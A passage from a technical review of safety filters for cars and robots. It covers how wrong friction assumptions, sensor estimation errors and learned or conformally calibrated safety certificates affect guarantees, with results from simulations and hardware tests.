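When the assumed friction was right, the filter kept the car on the track in all 30 trials at every level of grip. It also did so when the assumption was off by up to about 0.10. Beyond that, failures rose quickly. With a true μ of 0.92, the results were:

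| Assumed μ | Error | Trials in which the car left the track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.62 | −0.30 | About 90% |
| 0.72 | −0.20 | 40% |
| 0.82 to 1.02 | Up to 0.10 either way | None |
| 1.12 | +0.20 | 43% |
| 1.22 | +0.30 | About 90% |

The difference between 40% and 43% is one trial out of 30. Thirty trials without a failure are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because a filter that fails 9% of the time would pass such a test about once in 17 attempts. But the overall pattern is far too strong to be chance.

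Assuming too little grip can also be unsafe. In the braking formula, a low guess for μ only makes the car stop early, but on a track, a wrong guess in either direction makes the filter predict the wrong motion. If the filter assumes too much grip, it intervenes too little, and the car slides off. If it assumes too little, it intervenes more often and applies commands suited to a slippery road. Sahin and colleagues report that these commands can also take the car off the track. A plausible mechanism is that a large steering angle, which would turn the car only gently on a slippery road, turns it sharply on one with good grip and sends it off the inside of the bend.

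On slippery ground, overestimating friction is worse than underestimating it. With a true μ of 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to failure in 73% of trials, while assuming 0.52 led to failure in 17%. The braking formula partly explains this. At 20 m/s, overestimating μ by 0.20 makes the calculated braking distance 4.0 m too short if the true value is 0.92, but 6.2 m too short if it is 0.72. It is less clear why underestimating μ causes fewer failures as the ground gets more slippery. One reason may be that the filtered car drives more slowly on slippery roads, so an overcorrection moves it a shorter distance before the filter can respond.

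Sahin and colleagues also trained a certificate for μ = 0.92 alone. With this certificate, the car stayed on the track at that value but left it in every trial at 0.4 and 0.6, in a third of trials at 1.2, and in more than half at 1.6 and 2.0.

### Tests on a full-size car

The researchers then installed the filter in an electric passenger car on a closed skidpad, a paved area for driving at the limit of grip. The surface was dry, and they had identified its μ as 0.92. A professional driver tried to leave the marked track at speeds of up to 20.8 m/s. The filter changed the driver's command 84% of the time, and near the edge of the safe set it often steered the opposite way. The car's center of gravity stayed on the track in every session. The certificate doesn't cover rollover or the wheels, which could cross the line while the center of gravity stayed inside.

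To test the effect of a wrong assumption, they set the assumed μ to 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 and 1.00, and the car stayed on the track each time. In simulation, the first failures came at 0.72 and 1.12, but they didn't try those values on the car. The car tests therefore support the middle of the range that simulation predicted to be safe, but they can't show where that range ends. They also varied only the assumed friction, not the road surface. Nor was there a clear effect on how often the filter intervened, because two consecutive drives at 0.85 differed by 23 percentage points, while the drives at 0.80 and 0.92 differed by only 4.

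The car's measured accelerations also disagreed with the model, although the car stayed on the track. The model predicted more acceleration than the car achieved over much of the operating range, and less near the limit. The largest gap was 3.22 m/s², in the sideways direction on an oval course, which is more than a third of the 9.0 m/s² that a μ of 0.92 allows in total. The highest accelerations, around 0.99 g, exceeded that limit, which suggests that no single μ describes this car very well.

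### Robots that slip

*Dynamic Walking on Slippery Surfaces* (Ma, Or and Ames, 2018) describes AMBER-3M, a 21.6 kg two-legged robot that walked on a treadmill. Its usual demonstration gait relied on the assumption that the standing foot never slips. Many visitors had tried to make the robot fall and had almost never succeeded, but a few drops of lubricant stopped it from walking. The visitors had presumably never tested it on a slippery surface, so their attempts did not show whether it could handle low friction.

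Ma and colleagues then planned a gait in which the foot slides 3 cm per step. With this gait the robot walked on three levels of lubrication and on the dry treadmill, though not at every speed. On the most slippery surface it walked at 0.26 to 0.42 m/s.

*On Terrain-Aware Locomotion for Legged Robots* (2022) describes a milder case, a simulation of a four-legged robot whose controller assumed μ = 1.0 on a floor where it was 0.4. The robot's feet slipped slightly as it crawled at 0.11 m/s. Gradually correcting the assumed μ eliminated the slips and allowed the robot to speed up to 0.16 m/s.

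A proof can use the right value of μ but assume the wrong law of friction. *Global asymptotic stability of a PID control system with Coulomb friction* (Bisoffi, Da Lio and colleagues, 2016) proves that a sliding mass under a suitably tuned PID controller always comes to rest at its target. The proof assumes that friction on a stationary mass can be no greater than friction on a moving one. In real machines it usually is greater, which can make the mass *hunt*. It sticks short of the target, the integral term builds up until the mass breaks free, and then it overshoots and sticks again. The paper also shows that if the extra friction is small, the error eventually stays small, although the mass is no longer guaranteed to reach the target.

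### Estimating friction while driving

Ordinary sensors can't solve this problem by measuring μ continuously. A tire below its limit delivers whatever force the driver asks for, so braking at 0.3 g feels the same whether μ is 0.5 or 0.9, and shows only that μ is at least 0.3. The car's motion reveals the limit only when the car comes close to it.

Oeltjen and colleagues review methods for estimating the friction coefficient μ. Cameras, lasers and microphones can identify the type of surface before the car slips, but they usually give only a coarse value of μ and often need a lot of training data. Other methods infer μ from the car's motion using a model of the vehicle or tire, whose parameters can also be wrong. Their own method, for a one-tenth-scale racing car, avoids tire models. It computes μ from the acceleration once the measured motion departs from the commanded motion. This assumes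 a flat road and negligible air drag, and it works only after the car has started to slip.

The sweep suggests that a friction estimate would have to be within about 0.10 of the true value. In *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, Ojala (2026) tested eight versions of common online estimators on a simulated drive with hard braking and sharp steering. Four of them had average errors between 0.26 and 0.29. The other four, which ignore measurements when the tires are barely slipping, had average errors between 0.10 and 0.14. Even the best estimator's average error was therefore about as large as the filter's whole tolerance. The comparison is rough because the two studies simulated different cars, but Ojala chose the aggressive drive to make friction easy to observe and expects worse results in normal driving.

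Ojala's own method estimated friction with an average error of 0.05 by processing the recording after the drive. Other cars could use the resulting map of friction along the route, but it would help them only if the road hasn't changed since and their tires grip about as well as the first car's.

Overestimates can be particularly hard to correct. In *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), the four-legged robot HOUND walked from a floor with a measured μ of 1.0 onto acrylic boards covered in boric acid powder, where μ was 0.19. The estimator started from a default of 0.8. It compared the robot's measured motion with the motion predicted by a contact model and adjusted μ in whichever direction reduced the difference.

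With μ = 0.8, however, the model may predict that the foot grips with force to spare. A slightly lower μ then gives the same prediction, so the estimator gets no signal to lower its estimate, which stays at 0.8 while the robot slides. Kim and colleagues observed that this happened often when the estimate was far above the true value. They fixed it by smoothing the contact law so that a small change in μ always affects the calculation. The estimator then found the low friction from every starting value they tried between 0.05 and 1.0. It still works only when the robot slips, and the estimate returns to 0.8 after half a second without significant slipping. The robot therefore steps onto each new slippery patch with an estimate that is too high.

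### Planning for the worst friction

A designer who doesn't know μ exactly can specify a range and prepare for the worst value in it. Sahin and colleagues did this by taking the lowest V over a band of ±10% around the assumed friction. The car never left the track. At μ = 0.6 it averaged 8.7 m/s instead of 9.5 m/s, but at 0.4 it lost no speed. The band was centered on the true friction in all of these runs, so they measured how much the band slows the car but not how well it protects the car when the assumed friction is wrong.

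A positive V at every μ in the band means only that for each μ there is some command that saves the car. The controller has to choose without knowing the true μ, and there may be no single command that works for all of them, since the sweep showed that commands suited to low grip can fail on high grip. A full worst-case calculation would put the unknown μ inside the recursion, next to the disturbance.

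A guarantee that covers a wide range of friction can require following distances so long that few people would buy a car that always kept them. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculate how far one car must stay behind another when both travel at 25 m/s and the leader may brake arbitrarily hard. The distance is 48.6 m if the following car can brake at 1 g or more, and 727 m if ice might limit it to 0.05 g.

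Assuming a low value of μ is cautious for the following car but not for the leading car. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) points out that underestimating the friction under the leading car makes the computed gap too small, because that car can stop sooner than expected. The worst case is ice under the following car and dry road under the leading car.

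Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many narrow bands, such as dry flat road or icy hills, and proving safety separately for each. The car can then keep a short following distance in good weather. Each proof holds only if the car is in the band it covers, so the uncertainty is now about whether the system has selected the right band. The system can use indirect evidence to choose, for example by switching to a cautious band before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing.

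In some tasks, a robot can plan for the worst-case friction with little loss of performance. *Keep it Upright* (Heins and Schoellig, 2023) describes a robot that carries objects on a tray like a waiter. Its controller assumes the lowest friction at which the objects could rest on the tray at all. This is usually zero, although the measured values were between 0.26 and 0.42. The robot tilts the tray as it accelerates, so the objects press straight into it and hardly need friction to stay in place. It carried up to seven objects this way, but moved more slowly than it did with a controller that assumed 90% of the measured friction. The larger tilt occasionally made objects slide, so planning for zero friction did not remove every risk. A car cannot plan for zero friction, because it needs friction to steer and brake.

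### Making friction an input to the certificate

The network that Sahin and colleagues trained avoids most of the slowdown that comes from assuming worst-case friction. Given the correct μ, it kept the car on the track at every tested value from 0.4 to 2.0. On tracks it had trained on, the car was at most about 2% slower than with a certificate trained only for that value of μ.

This remedy still assumes that an estimate of μ within about 0.10 of the true value is available, and that one value holds for the full 12 seconds that V covers. At 13 m/s the car travels about 156 m in that time. Koopman and colleagues describe a car that starts down a steep hill on dry pavement and meets ice halfway. Even if the estimate of μ at the top of the hill were perfectly accurate, the certificate would still classify as safe states from which the car can't stop.

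An engineer could combine the remedies by using the lowest V over a range of μ supplied by an estimator. But the best online estimators in Ojala's simulation were off by 0.10 on average, so the range would have to be wider than the ±10% that Sahin and colleagues tried, and the car would probably lose more speed.

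## Errors in what the sensors report

The certificates described so far assume the controller knows the machine's position and speed, but it has only estimates of them. If an estimate is wrong, the safety filter can fail even when its equations and parameters are all correct.

Take the wall robot with its exact motor on a level floor, and suppose its position sensor reads 0.4 m short. The filter computes the gap from the state estimate x̂, which is x − 0.4, so the cap on the command becomes

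α(2 − x̂) = α(2.4 − x).

With α = 1 per second, a robot that always drives at the cap crosses the line after 1.8 seconds, when its display still shows 0.4 m to go. It ends up 0.4 m past the line, while the display shows it creeping up to the line and never crossing. The proof is still correct, but it shows only that the filter keeps the estimate x̂ from crossing the line.

Feedback doesn't correct this error because it relies on the faulty reading. A larger α would reduce the overshoot caused by a drift, but the faulty reading causes an overshoot of 0.4 m for every α. A larger α only makes the robot reach that overshoot sooner.

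### A barrier condition for a wrong estimate

If the designer knows that the reading is wrong by at most ε, the wall robot needs only a small repair: subtract ε from the gap. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, work out the equivalent for machines with more complicated dynamics. Split the rate of change of h into two parts:

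dh/dt = F(x) + G(x)·u

F is the rate at which h would change with no command, and G describes how strongly each command changes h. The ordinary barrier condition at the true state is then

F(x) + G(x)·u + αh(x) ≥ 0.

The filter can evaluate this only at x̂, so the question is how much lower the left side could be at x. A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the most that it can change per unit of distance between two states. Call these constants L_F for F, L_G for G and L_h for αh. If x lies within ε of x̂, moving from x̂ to x can lower F by at most L_F·ε, αh by at most L_h·ε, and G·u by at most L_G·ε·‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is the size of the command. The robust condition demands enough slack to absorb all three:

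F(x̂) + G(x̂)·u + αh(x̂) ≥ a + b·‖u‖

a = (L_F + L_h)·ε

b = L_G·ε

Any command that satisfies this also satisfies the ordinary condition at every state within ε of the estimate, including the true state. If ε = 0, both corrections are zero and only the ordinary condition remains.

For the wall robot, F is 0 and G is −1 everywhere, so only αh varies. This gives a = αε and b = 0, which is the same as subtracting ε from the gap. With ε = 0.4 m, the robot now stops at the line if its sensor reads 0.4 m short, 0.4 m early if the sensor is exact, and 0.8 m early if the sensor reads 0.4 m long.

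The term b·‖u‖ matters when the effect of a command depends on the state. Steering left takes a car away from an obstacle on its right, but if the estimate has the obstacle on the wrong side, the same command steers into it, and a harder turn is worse. When b is at least as large as ‖G(x̂)‖, a stronger command costs as much as it gains, so the machine has to be safe with no command at all. A robust command therefore exists only if ε is smaller than the larger of these two numbers:

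‖G(x̂)‖ / L_G  and  (F(x̂) + αh(x̂)) / (L_F + L_h)

With a larger error, no command satisfies the filter's safety condition. Engineers often add a *slack variable*, which allows violations of the condition but penalizes them, so that the filter always returns a command. Dean and colleagues point out that a filter relaxed this way may no longer enforce safety.

### The Segway experiments

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) tested the condition on a Segway whose position had to stay below 2 m, the same limit as the wall robot's. Commanding zero speed doesn't stop a Segway right away, because it has to lean back first, which requires rolling its wheels forward. The filter therefore simulates the next second under a backup controller that brings the Segway upright. It requires the position to stay below 2 m throughout, and the final state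 to lie in a region where the backup controller can keep the Segway. The robust version applies the corrections a and b at several points along this simulated path.

In simulation, the Segway drove forward at 1 m/s with a position estimate equal to its true position minus a constant 0.4 m. With the ordinary filter, the true position left the safe set after 3 seconds. With the robust filter, both the true position and the estimate stayed inside.

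The real Segway estimated its position with a camera and software that tracks features in the image. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position again stayed in the safe set, but the true position left it after 6.7 seconds. The robust filter, with ε set to 0.4 m, kept the Segway away from a wall of boxes placed beyond the limit.

The proof behind the second result depends on several assumptions that the experiment could not confirm. Cosner and colleagues compared the camera's position estimates with motion-capture measurements and chose 0.4 m as the upper limit on the error. For outdoor runs, they used the wheel encoders as ground truth because the encoders had closely matched motion capture on short trials. But encoders are wrong when wheels slip, and a camera that is accurate to 0.4 m in one building may be less accurate in a dim corridor with blank walls. Cosner and colleagues also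 made the filter robust only to position errors, since the speed and tilt readings were highly accurate.

The Lipschitz constants are easier to overlook. Cosner and colleagues found some by inspecting the equations and others by sampling states in simulation and taking the steepest slope they found. The steepest slope in a sample can't exceed the true constant and will usually fall below it, so sampling tends to make the corrections too small. But the filter also applies one worst-case constant everywhere, which makes the corrections larger than necessary at most states. The successful run suggests that the corrections were large enough for this Segway, but the theorem requires a true upper limit on the slope.

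### Bias and random noise

Sensor errors that stay the same from one reading to the next are called *bias*, and they do far more harm to the wall robot than errors that average out. Let e be the reading error, x̂ − x. At the speed limit, the gap to the line changes at the rate

d(gap)/dt = −α(gap − e),

so the gap chases the error. If e stays at −0.4 m, the gap eventually gets there too. If e instead swings like a sine wave between −0.4 and +0.4 m ten times a second, the robot can't follow, and with α = 1 per second it goes only about 6 mm past the line.

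The robust condition depends only on the largest possible error, so it holds the robot back by 40 cm in both cases. An engineer could reduce the noise by averaging recent readings, but this doesn't reduce bias, and it adds a delay. At 1 m/s, the average of the last second's positions is half a metre behind the robot. The averaged reading therefore understates how far the robot has travelled, which is the dangerous direction for an error.

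A second difficulty is that common noise models put no upper limit on the error. Suppose the position reading has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, independent from one reading to the next, and the filter runs 250 times a second, as the Segway's did. A reading will then be short by more than 0.4 m about once every two minutes. Raising ε to 0.5 m reduces the frequency of readings that are short by more than ε to about once every four hours, and raising it to 0.6 m reduces it to about once every 47 days, but no finite ε rules them out. One such reading makes the theorem's premise false, though it may not take the robot over the line, because the gap responds slowly.

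Researchers who work with unbounded noise usually prove a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. In *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, Cosner (2025) distinguishes worst-case guarantees, which need bounded errors and often make robots very cautious, from probabilistic ones, which allow unbounded errors and a chosen level of risk. According to *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025), it is hard to ensure that a system stays in the safe set with probability one under Gaussian disturbances, so a promising alternative is to limit the probability that it leaves within a finite time.

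A simple version of the argument runs as follows. Suppose that h can never exceed M, and that the filter keeps the expected next value of h at or above ρ times its present value, with ρ slightly below 1. Run the machine many times, and count h as zero from the moment a run leaves the safe set. This can only raise the average, because h is negative when the run leaves. After K steps, the average is therefore still at least ρ^K·h(0). No run contributes more than M, so the probability of still being inside is at least

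ρ^K·h(0)/M.

If the machine starts at h = M and ρ is 0.9999, this guarantees at least a 90% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps, but only 37% for 10,000. The bound replaces the premise about ε with one about the noise distribution, which the filter needs to compute the expected value. A constant bias missing from the assumed distribution would invalidate this proof too.

### Building the filter without knowing the error

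Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, avoid using ε in the design at all. Their condition, in its simplest form, is

F(x̂) + G(x̂)·u + αh(x̂) ≥ γ₁‖G(x̂)‖ + γ₂‖G(x̂)‖²,

where the designer picks the positive constants γ₁ and γ₂. The idea is that a wrong estimate can hurt the machine only through the command it leads to. If the controller's command changes by at most L_k per unit of distance in the state, an error of size ε has the same effect as an unwanted push of size d = L_k·ε at the actuators. That push can lower dh/dt by at most d·‖G‖. If d is no larger than γ₁, the first term covers it and the original safe set stays invariant. If d is larger, the second term limits the damage, and the state stays where

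h ≥ −(d − γ₁)²/(4αγ₂).

With this condition, a designer who underestimates the error still has a guarantee, but for a somewhat larger invariant set. If commands are unlimited, the condition can also be satisfied for every ordinary barrier function, which is not true of the measurement-robust condition. In a one-dimensional simulation that started slightly outside the safe set, a large enough error made the state grow without bound under the measurement-robust filter, but the state stayed bounded under the filter that uses this condition.

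Which set is safe still depends on the size of the error. For the wall robot, the two terms move the stopping point back by (γ₁ + γ₂)/α. With both constants at 0.2 and α = 1 per second, the robot stops 0.4 m early if its sensor is exact, at the line if the sensor reads 0.4 m short, and 0.2 m past the line if it reads 0.6 m short. A designer can build this filter without a bound on the error, but can't then tell which of these will happen.

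Choosing very large constants does not solve the problem. In a simulated corridor that extended 1 m to either side, a robot with both constants set to 2 stayed near the center and stopped following its path, even though the error setting was only 0.1. Large constants can also make the command more sensitive to small changes in the estimate. This raises L_k, so beyond some point, increasing the constants reduces the error the filter can tolerate.

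### Errors that grow where they matter

A single value of ε suits an error that is about the same everywhere, but many sensors have errors that vary. Legged and wheeled robots often estimate position by *odometry*, which adds up their own movements, so the error accumulates with distance. If the wall robot's odometer reads 18% short, the error is zero at the start and the robot stops at 2.44 m. If the line were at 10 m, the robot would stop 2.2 m past it. A value of ε measured on the short course would be far too small for the long one.

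The 18% comes from a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, which underestimated the distance it had walked by up to that much. Rober, Jia and How (2026) report this in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. They also added a sideways bias of 15 cm to the robot's position estimate and sent it past two obstacles. With an ordinary barrier filter, it collided in three of ten trials. In some trials the bias put the estimate on the far side of the first obstacle, so the filter corrected too little. In others the robot was further along than it estimated and hit the second obstacle.

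Their own filter had no collisions in ten trials. It replaces the correction terms with the output of a neural network, which takes the estimate and the current error bound as inputs. They first trained the network to imitate a worst-case calculation, then refined it on simulated runs with penalties for unsafe states and unnecessary intervention. With so few trials, all three collisions would occur with the ordinary filter about one time in ten even if the two filters were equally good.

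Their simulations of a flying quadrotor, with 1,000 flights for each filter and noise level, give a clearer comparison:

| Filter | Uses an error bound | Unsafe flights, noise level 0.1 | Unsafe flights, noise level 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary barrier function | No | 0.1% | 17.7% |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | No | 0% | 15.5% |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1.0 | No | 0% | 3.8% |
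| The same filter with constants retuned in flight | Yes | 0% | 15.7% |
| Worst-case calculation that the network imitates | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Learned correction | Yes | 0% | 0% |

The learned filter has no formal guarantee and needs a known error bound. In the simpler planar version of the test, Rober and colleagues drew each error at random from within the bound they gave the filter. On the Go2, they set the bound to cover the drift they had measured and the bias they had added. The results therefore support the filter when the bound is right, but don't show how it behaves when the bound is too small.

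A robot can also take the error bound from its own estimator. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) drove a tracked robot on a raised platform, using a camera and an inertial sensor to estimate its position. With the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set to zero, the robot fell off the platform after 24 seconds and tipped over. A second version of the controller relaxed both constants when the robot was far from any boundary. It was safe in simulation with a fixed error range, but violated the safety limits on the real robot, where the uncertainty changed over time. A third version, which retuned the constants at every control step from the estimator's 95% confidence interval, stayed safe.

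Even an accurate 95% interval misses the true position one time in twenty. The estimator computes the interval from its own model of the camera and the motion. If that model is wrong, the interval may be too narrow when the error is largest.

Learned estimators have a related weakness. Dean and colleagues note that analyses of machine learning usually concern the average error, whereas a safety proof needs a bound at every state. In their model of a camera-based estimator, the bound shrinks with more training images from nearby states. Images from the edge of the safe set may well be scarce, because careful operators keep away from it. For their simulated Segway, they avoided this scarcity by collecting 800 images on an even grid, and set the error bound ε to 0.2. The largest error during the robust filter's run was 0.201, so the theorem did not cover that run, although the Segway stayed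 safe.

### A filter for robot arms

How accurate the state has to be depends on what the filter does with it. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) studies this for robot arms run by *vision-language-action policies*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The paper's filter tests the policy's first proposal in an exact copy of the simulated world before each movement, rather than using a barrier function. If a violation occurs in the copy, such as pushing a bystander object more than 5 mm, the filter tries 15 further proposals and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all of them are unsafe, it also considers lifting the arm out of the way.

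With exact positions, this raised the share of runs without a violation for a policy called π0.5 by 11.5 percentage points on one set of tasks, LIBERO-Spatial, and from 70.5% to 94.0% on another, LIBERO-10. Bolla then added Gaussian errors to the positions of objects that the robot wasn't touching. A median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10, although the LIBERO-10 confidence intervals with and without the error overlap.

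Part of the loss occurs because the errors also disturb the check on whether an object has moved 5 mm. Without that effect, the losses were 39% and 21%. Most of the remaining loss comes from the filter choosing the wrong alternative. In separate tests on saved LIBERO-Spatial decisions, a median error of 2.35 mm hardly affected how well the filter detected that the first proposal was dangerous. But the share of cases in which it then picked a safe alternative fell from 100% to 61%, compared with 28% for random picking. Two proposals from the same policy may differ by only a few millimetres, so a small error can reverse their ranking.

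The choice was sometimes more sensitive to other inputs than to position. On LIBERO-10, changing the assumed friction by 10% in either direction impaired the choice more than a median position error of 9.42 mm did.

Gaussian errors also did less harm than those of a real estimator. A network that estimated positions from camera images had a median error of 0.56 mm on bystander objects, but one reading in ten was off by more than 3.4 mm. With this network, the filter kept 6.5 percentage points less of the safety gain than with Gaussian errors of a similar median. The network was less accurate on the objects that the task required the robot to handle, where one reading in ten was off by more than 19.5 mm. At a quarter of all decisions, its errors made the copy treat a limit as already broken. The filter checks only for new violations, so it could no longer flag that one.

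## Guarantees learned from data

Every correction so far requires the designer to supply a number, such as a limit on the drift, a range for the friction or a bound ε on the sensor error. Engineers can rarely derive these numbers from physics, so they usually measure errors and pick a limit that covers them. They also learn whole certificates from data when an exact calculation would be too large, as Sahin and colleagues did, or when nobody can write down the equations of motion, as with the pixels of a camera image.

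A learned function comes with no proof that it is right, but designers can offer a statistical guarantee that its error on a new case will stay below a given limit with at least a given probability. A common way to get such a guarantee is *conformal prediction*, which works for any learned function.

### From measured errors to a margin

Suppose an engineer has a learned model that predicts where the wall robot will be one second from now. Conformal prediction then takes five steps:

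1. Collect n *calibration* cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score for how bad the prediction was. Here the score is how far the robot went beyond its predicted position, or zero if it fell short.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate δ.
4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. This score is the *quantile*, q.
5. Add q to every future prediction.

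Suppose nine calibration runs give scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 15 cm, and δ is 0.2. Then k is 8 and q is 9 cm. The guarantee, called *coverage*, is that there is at least an 80% probability that the robot will go at most 9 cm beyond its predicted position on the next run.

The proof only involves counting. If the new case comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It exceeds q only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 20%. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad or the errors are not Gaussian, although a bad model will have a large q.

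The argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable.

The 80% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the formula for how much the coverage varies from one set to another. With nine cases, about one set in five produces a q that covers less than 70% of future runs. Nine cases can't support a 95% guarantee, because k would be 10, which is more than the number of cases. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 cases.

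### How a filter changes the cases it meets

A robot's successive states are not exchangeable, since each depends on the one before. Tabbara and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing only one calibration state from each run. But a filter can still break the exchangeability assumption, because it takes the robot to different states from those in the calibration runs.

Their simulated car has to overtake a slower vehicle and avoid an oncoming one. The ordinary controller ignores both vehicles. A filter switches control to a learned backup policy when a learned reachability value for the next state is zero or less. The researchers ran this filter, drew 10,000 states, and scored each state by how much the learned value overestimated the safety that the backup policy achieved from it. They then subtracted q from the learned value, so the calibrated filter switches to the backup policy earlier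 than the filter that produced the calibration data.

They did this for five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. With δ = 0.06, the results over 50 trials were:

| Network | Margin q | Trials with a collision or a departure from the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| No filter | – | 46% |

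The networks with larger margins had more violations, probably partly because q measures how much a network overestimates safety, so a large q is a sign of a poor network. But lowering δ, which enlarges the margin without changing the network, didn't steadily reduce violations either.

Tabbara and colleagues suggest two explanations for this. One is chance, because one trial out of 50 changes the rate by 2 percentage points. The other is that the backup policy had trained mainly on states where the ordinary controller was about to cause trouble. A large margin activates it while the car is still far from the other vehicles and the road edges, and it may steer unpredictably because it had little training in such states.

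An ensemble of the five networks used, at each step, the backup policy of whichever network had the highest value after subtracting its margin. It had violations in 4% of trials, nearly as few as the best network, even though it included the worst one.

The guarantee for the final filter comes from a second calibration, on whole trajectories. The engineer fixes the filter, runs it from fresh starting states and counts the failures. Each run counts as one case, so the steps within it can depend on each other. Two failures in 50 runs, for example, would give 95% confidence that at least 88% of runs are safe. This still assumes that the traffic and starting states in deployment resemble those in the test. If the engineer adjusts the filter after seeing the result, they have to repeat the test with new runs.

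### Cruise control behind a braking car

A guarantee for each step is much weaker than one for a whole run. If every prediction has a 90% chance of being covered, and the errors are independent, the chance that 500 in a row are covered is about 1 in 10²³.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, tested this kind of guarantee on simulated cruise control. Twelve controllers, eleven of them learned, each drove a car behind another that braked or moved in stop-and-go traffic. In some episodes the controlled car was 20% heavier than normal, climbed a 3° slope, or had both of these changes and a weakened actuator. Each episode lasted up to 50 seconds (500 steps) and counted as safe if the gap between the cars never fell below 3 m plus the distance the controlled car covers in 1.5 seconds.

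The researchers calibrated a one-step predictor on 500 transitions under normal conditions, with δ = 0.1. This gave a q of 0.092 on a score that combines the errors in speed (m/s) and gap (metres).

| Filter | Safe episodes out of 2,400 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1,001 |
| Barrier function with one assumed model | 1,785 |
| Fixed margin q | 2,133 |
| Margin adapted during the drive | 2,262 |
| Larger fixed margin, 0.45 | 2,287 |
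| Barrier function with eight models at once | 2,375 |

Without a filter, the car crashed in 904 episodes. It never crashed with any of the filters, so every failure with a filter was a case of following too closely. The safest filter used no conformal margin and instead required the command to be safe under all eight combinations of two masses, two slopes and two actuator strengths. The filters in the table differ in several ways, but Zhou and colleagues also tested the margin alone in a separate set of 2,400 episodes. Adding the margin, q, raised the number of safe episodes from 1,993 to 2,102.

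On fresh transitions, q covered 97% of the errors, more than the 90% promised. But in a test of 120 full-length episodes, every episode contained at least one error larger than q. The predictor assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed. When that car brakes at 4 m/s², its speed falls by 0.4 m/s in one 0.1-second step, which is more than four times q. About 97% of these larger errors occurred while the car in front was changing speed. The errors that the guarantee allows were therefore concentrated in the moments when the following car's safety depended most on a correct prediction. Even so, 79% of these episodes were safe, because a wrong prediction doesn't always lead to a violation.

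Zhou and colleagues also checked the premises of their proof, using a version of the filter built to satisfy them. They recorded 180 episodes, or 90,000 steps. On every step, the filter's constraints included the predictor from the calibration, and the margin was the size the proof requires. They did not assess whether the calibration errors were exchangeable or how far conditions on the road differed from those in calibration.

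The proof also requires that the command the car finally carries out satisfies the constraint, which was not always true. On 812 steps, even maximum braking violated the predicted constraint, so no available command could have satisfied it. On 439 of those steps, the real gap was also too small. Of the 180 episodes, 149 were safe.

### Margins that adapt during operation

*Adaptive conformal inference* does without exchangeability. It replaces the fixed miss rate δ with a working rate δₜ, which it updates after every step:

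δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + λ(δ − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't, and λ sets the speed of adaptation. A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the margin, and a correct prediction raises the rate slightly.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use this rule to decide when a filter should hand over to its backup policy. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from δ by at most

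(max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + λ) / (λT).

With the paper's settings of δ = δ₁ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the bound is 17/T, so after 1,000 steps the miss rate must lie between 18.3% and 21.7%, however the world behaves.

The bound doesn't limit when the misses occur. Suppose the predictions are accurate for 80 steps. The working rate then climbs from 0.2 to 1, and the margin shrinks to almost nothing. If conditions suddenly change, there can be up to 25 misses in a row before the working rate reaches zero and the filter is certain to hand over. The car could crash during those misses even if the long-run average stays on target.

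In this method, a miss means that the learned value was too high compared with a target that itself comes partly from the learned value of the next state, so a miss is not the same as an accident. Huriot and colleagues call the result a "soft safety guarantee". In one simulated navigation task, the robot averaged 20 unsafe steps per 1,000 with their filter, compared with 140 when the threshold was fixed, but the same learned value determined which steps counted as unsafe. The robot reached 0.8 goals per run with their filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 5.9 with no filter.

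A well-chosen fixed margin can work as well as adaptation. Zhou and colleagues picked a fixed margin on one set of episodes and tested it on another. The fixed margin kept 162 of 180 episodes safe and their adaptive filter kept 158, a difference small enough to be chance.

### World models that predict wrongly

A *world model* is a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how a command will change that state. Designers can train a safety value function on runs simulated by the model, without writing down equations of motion. Errors in the world model carry over to the value function.

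In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car. They then added a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Two existing filters, both designed to cope with model error, let the car hit an obstacle.

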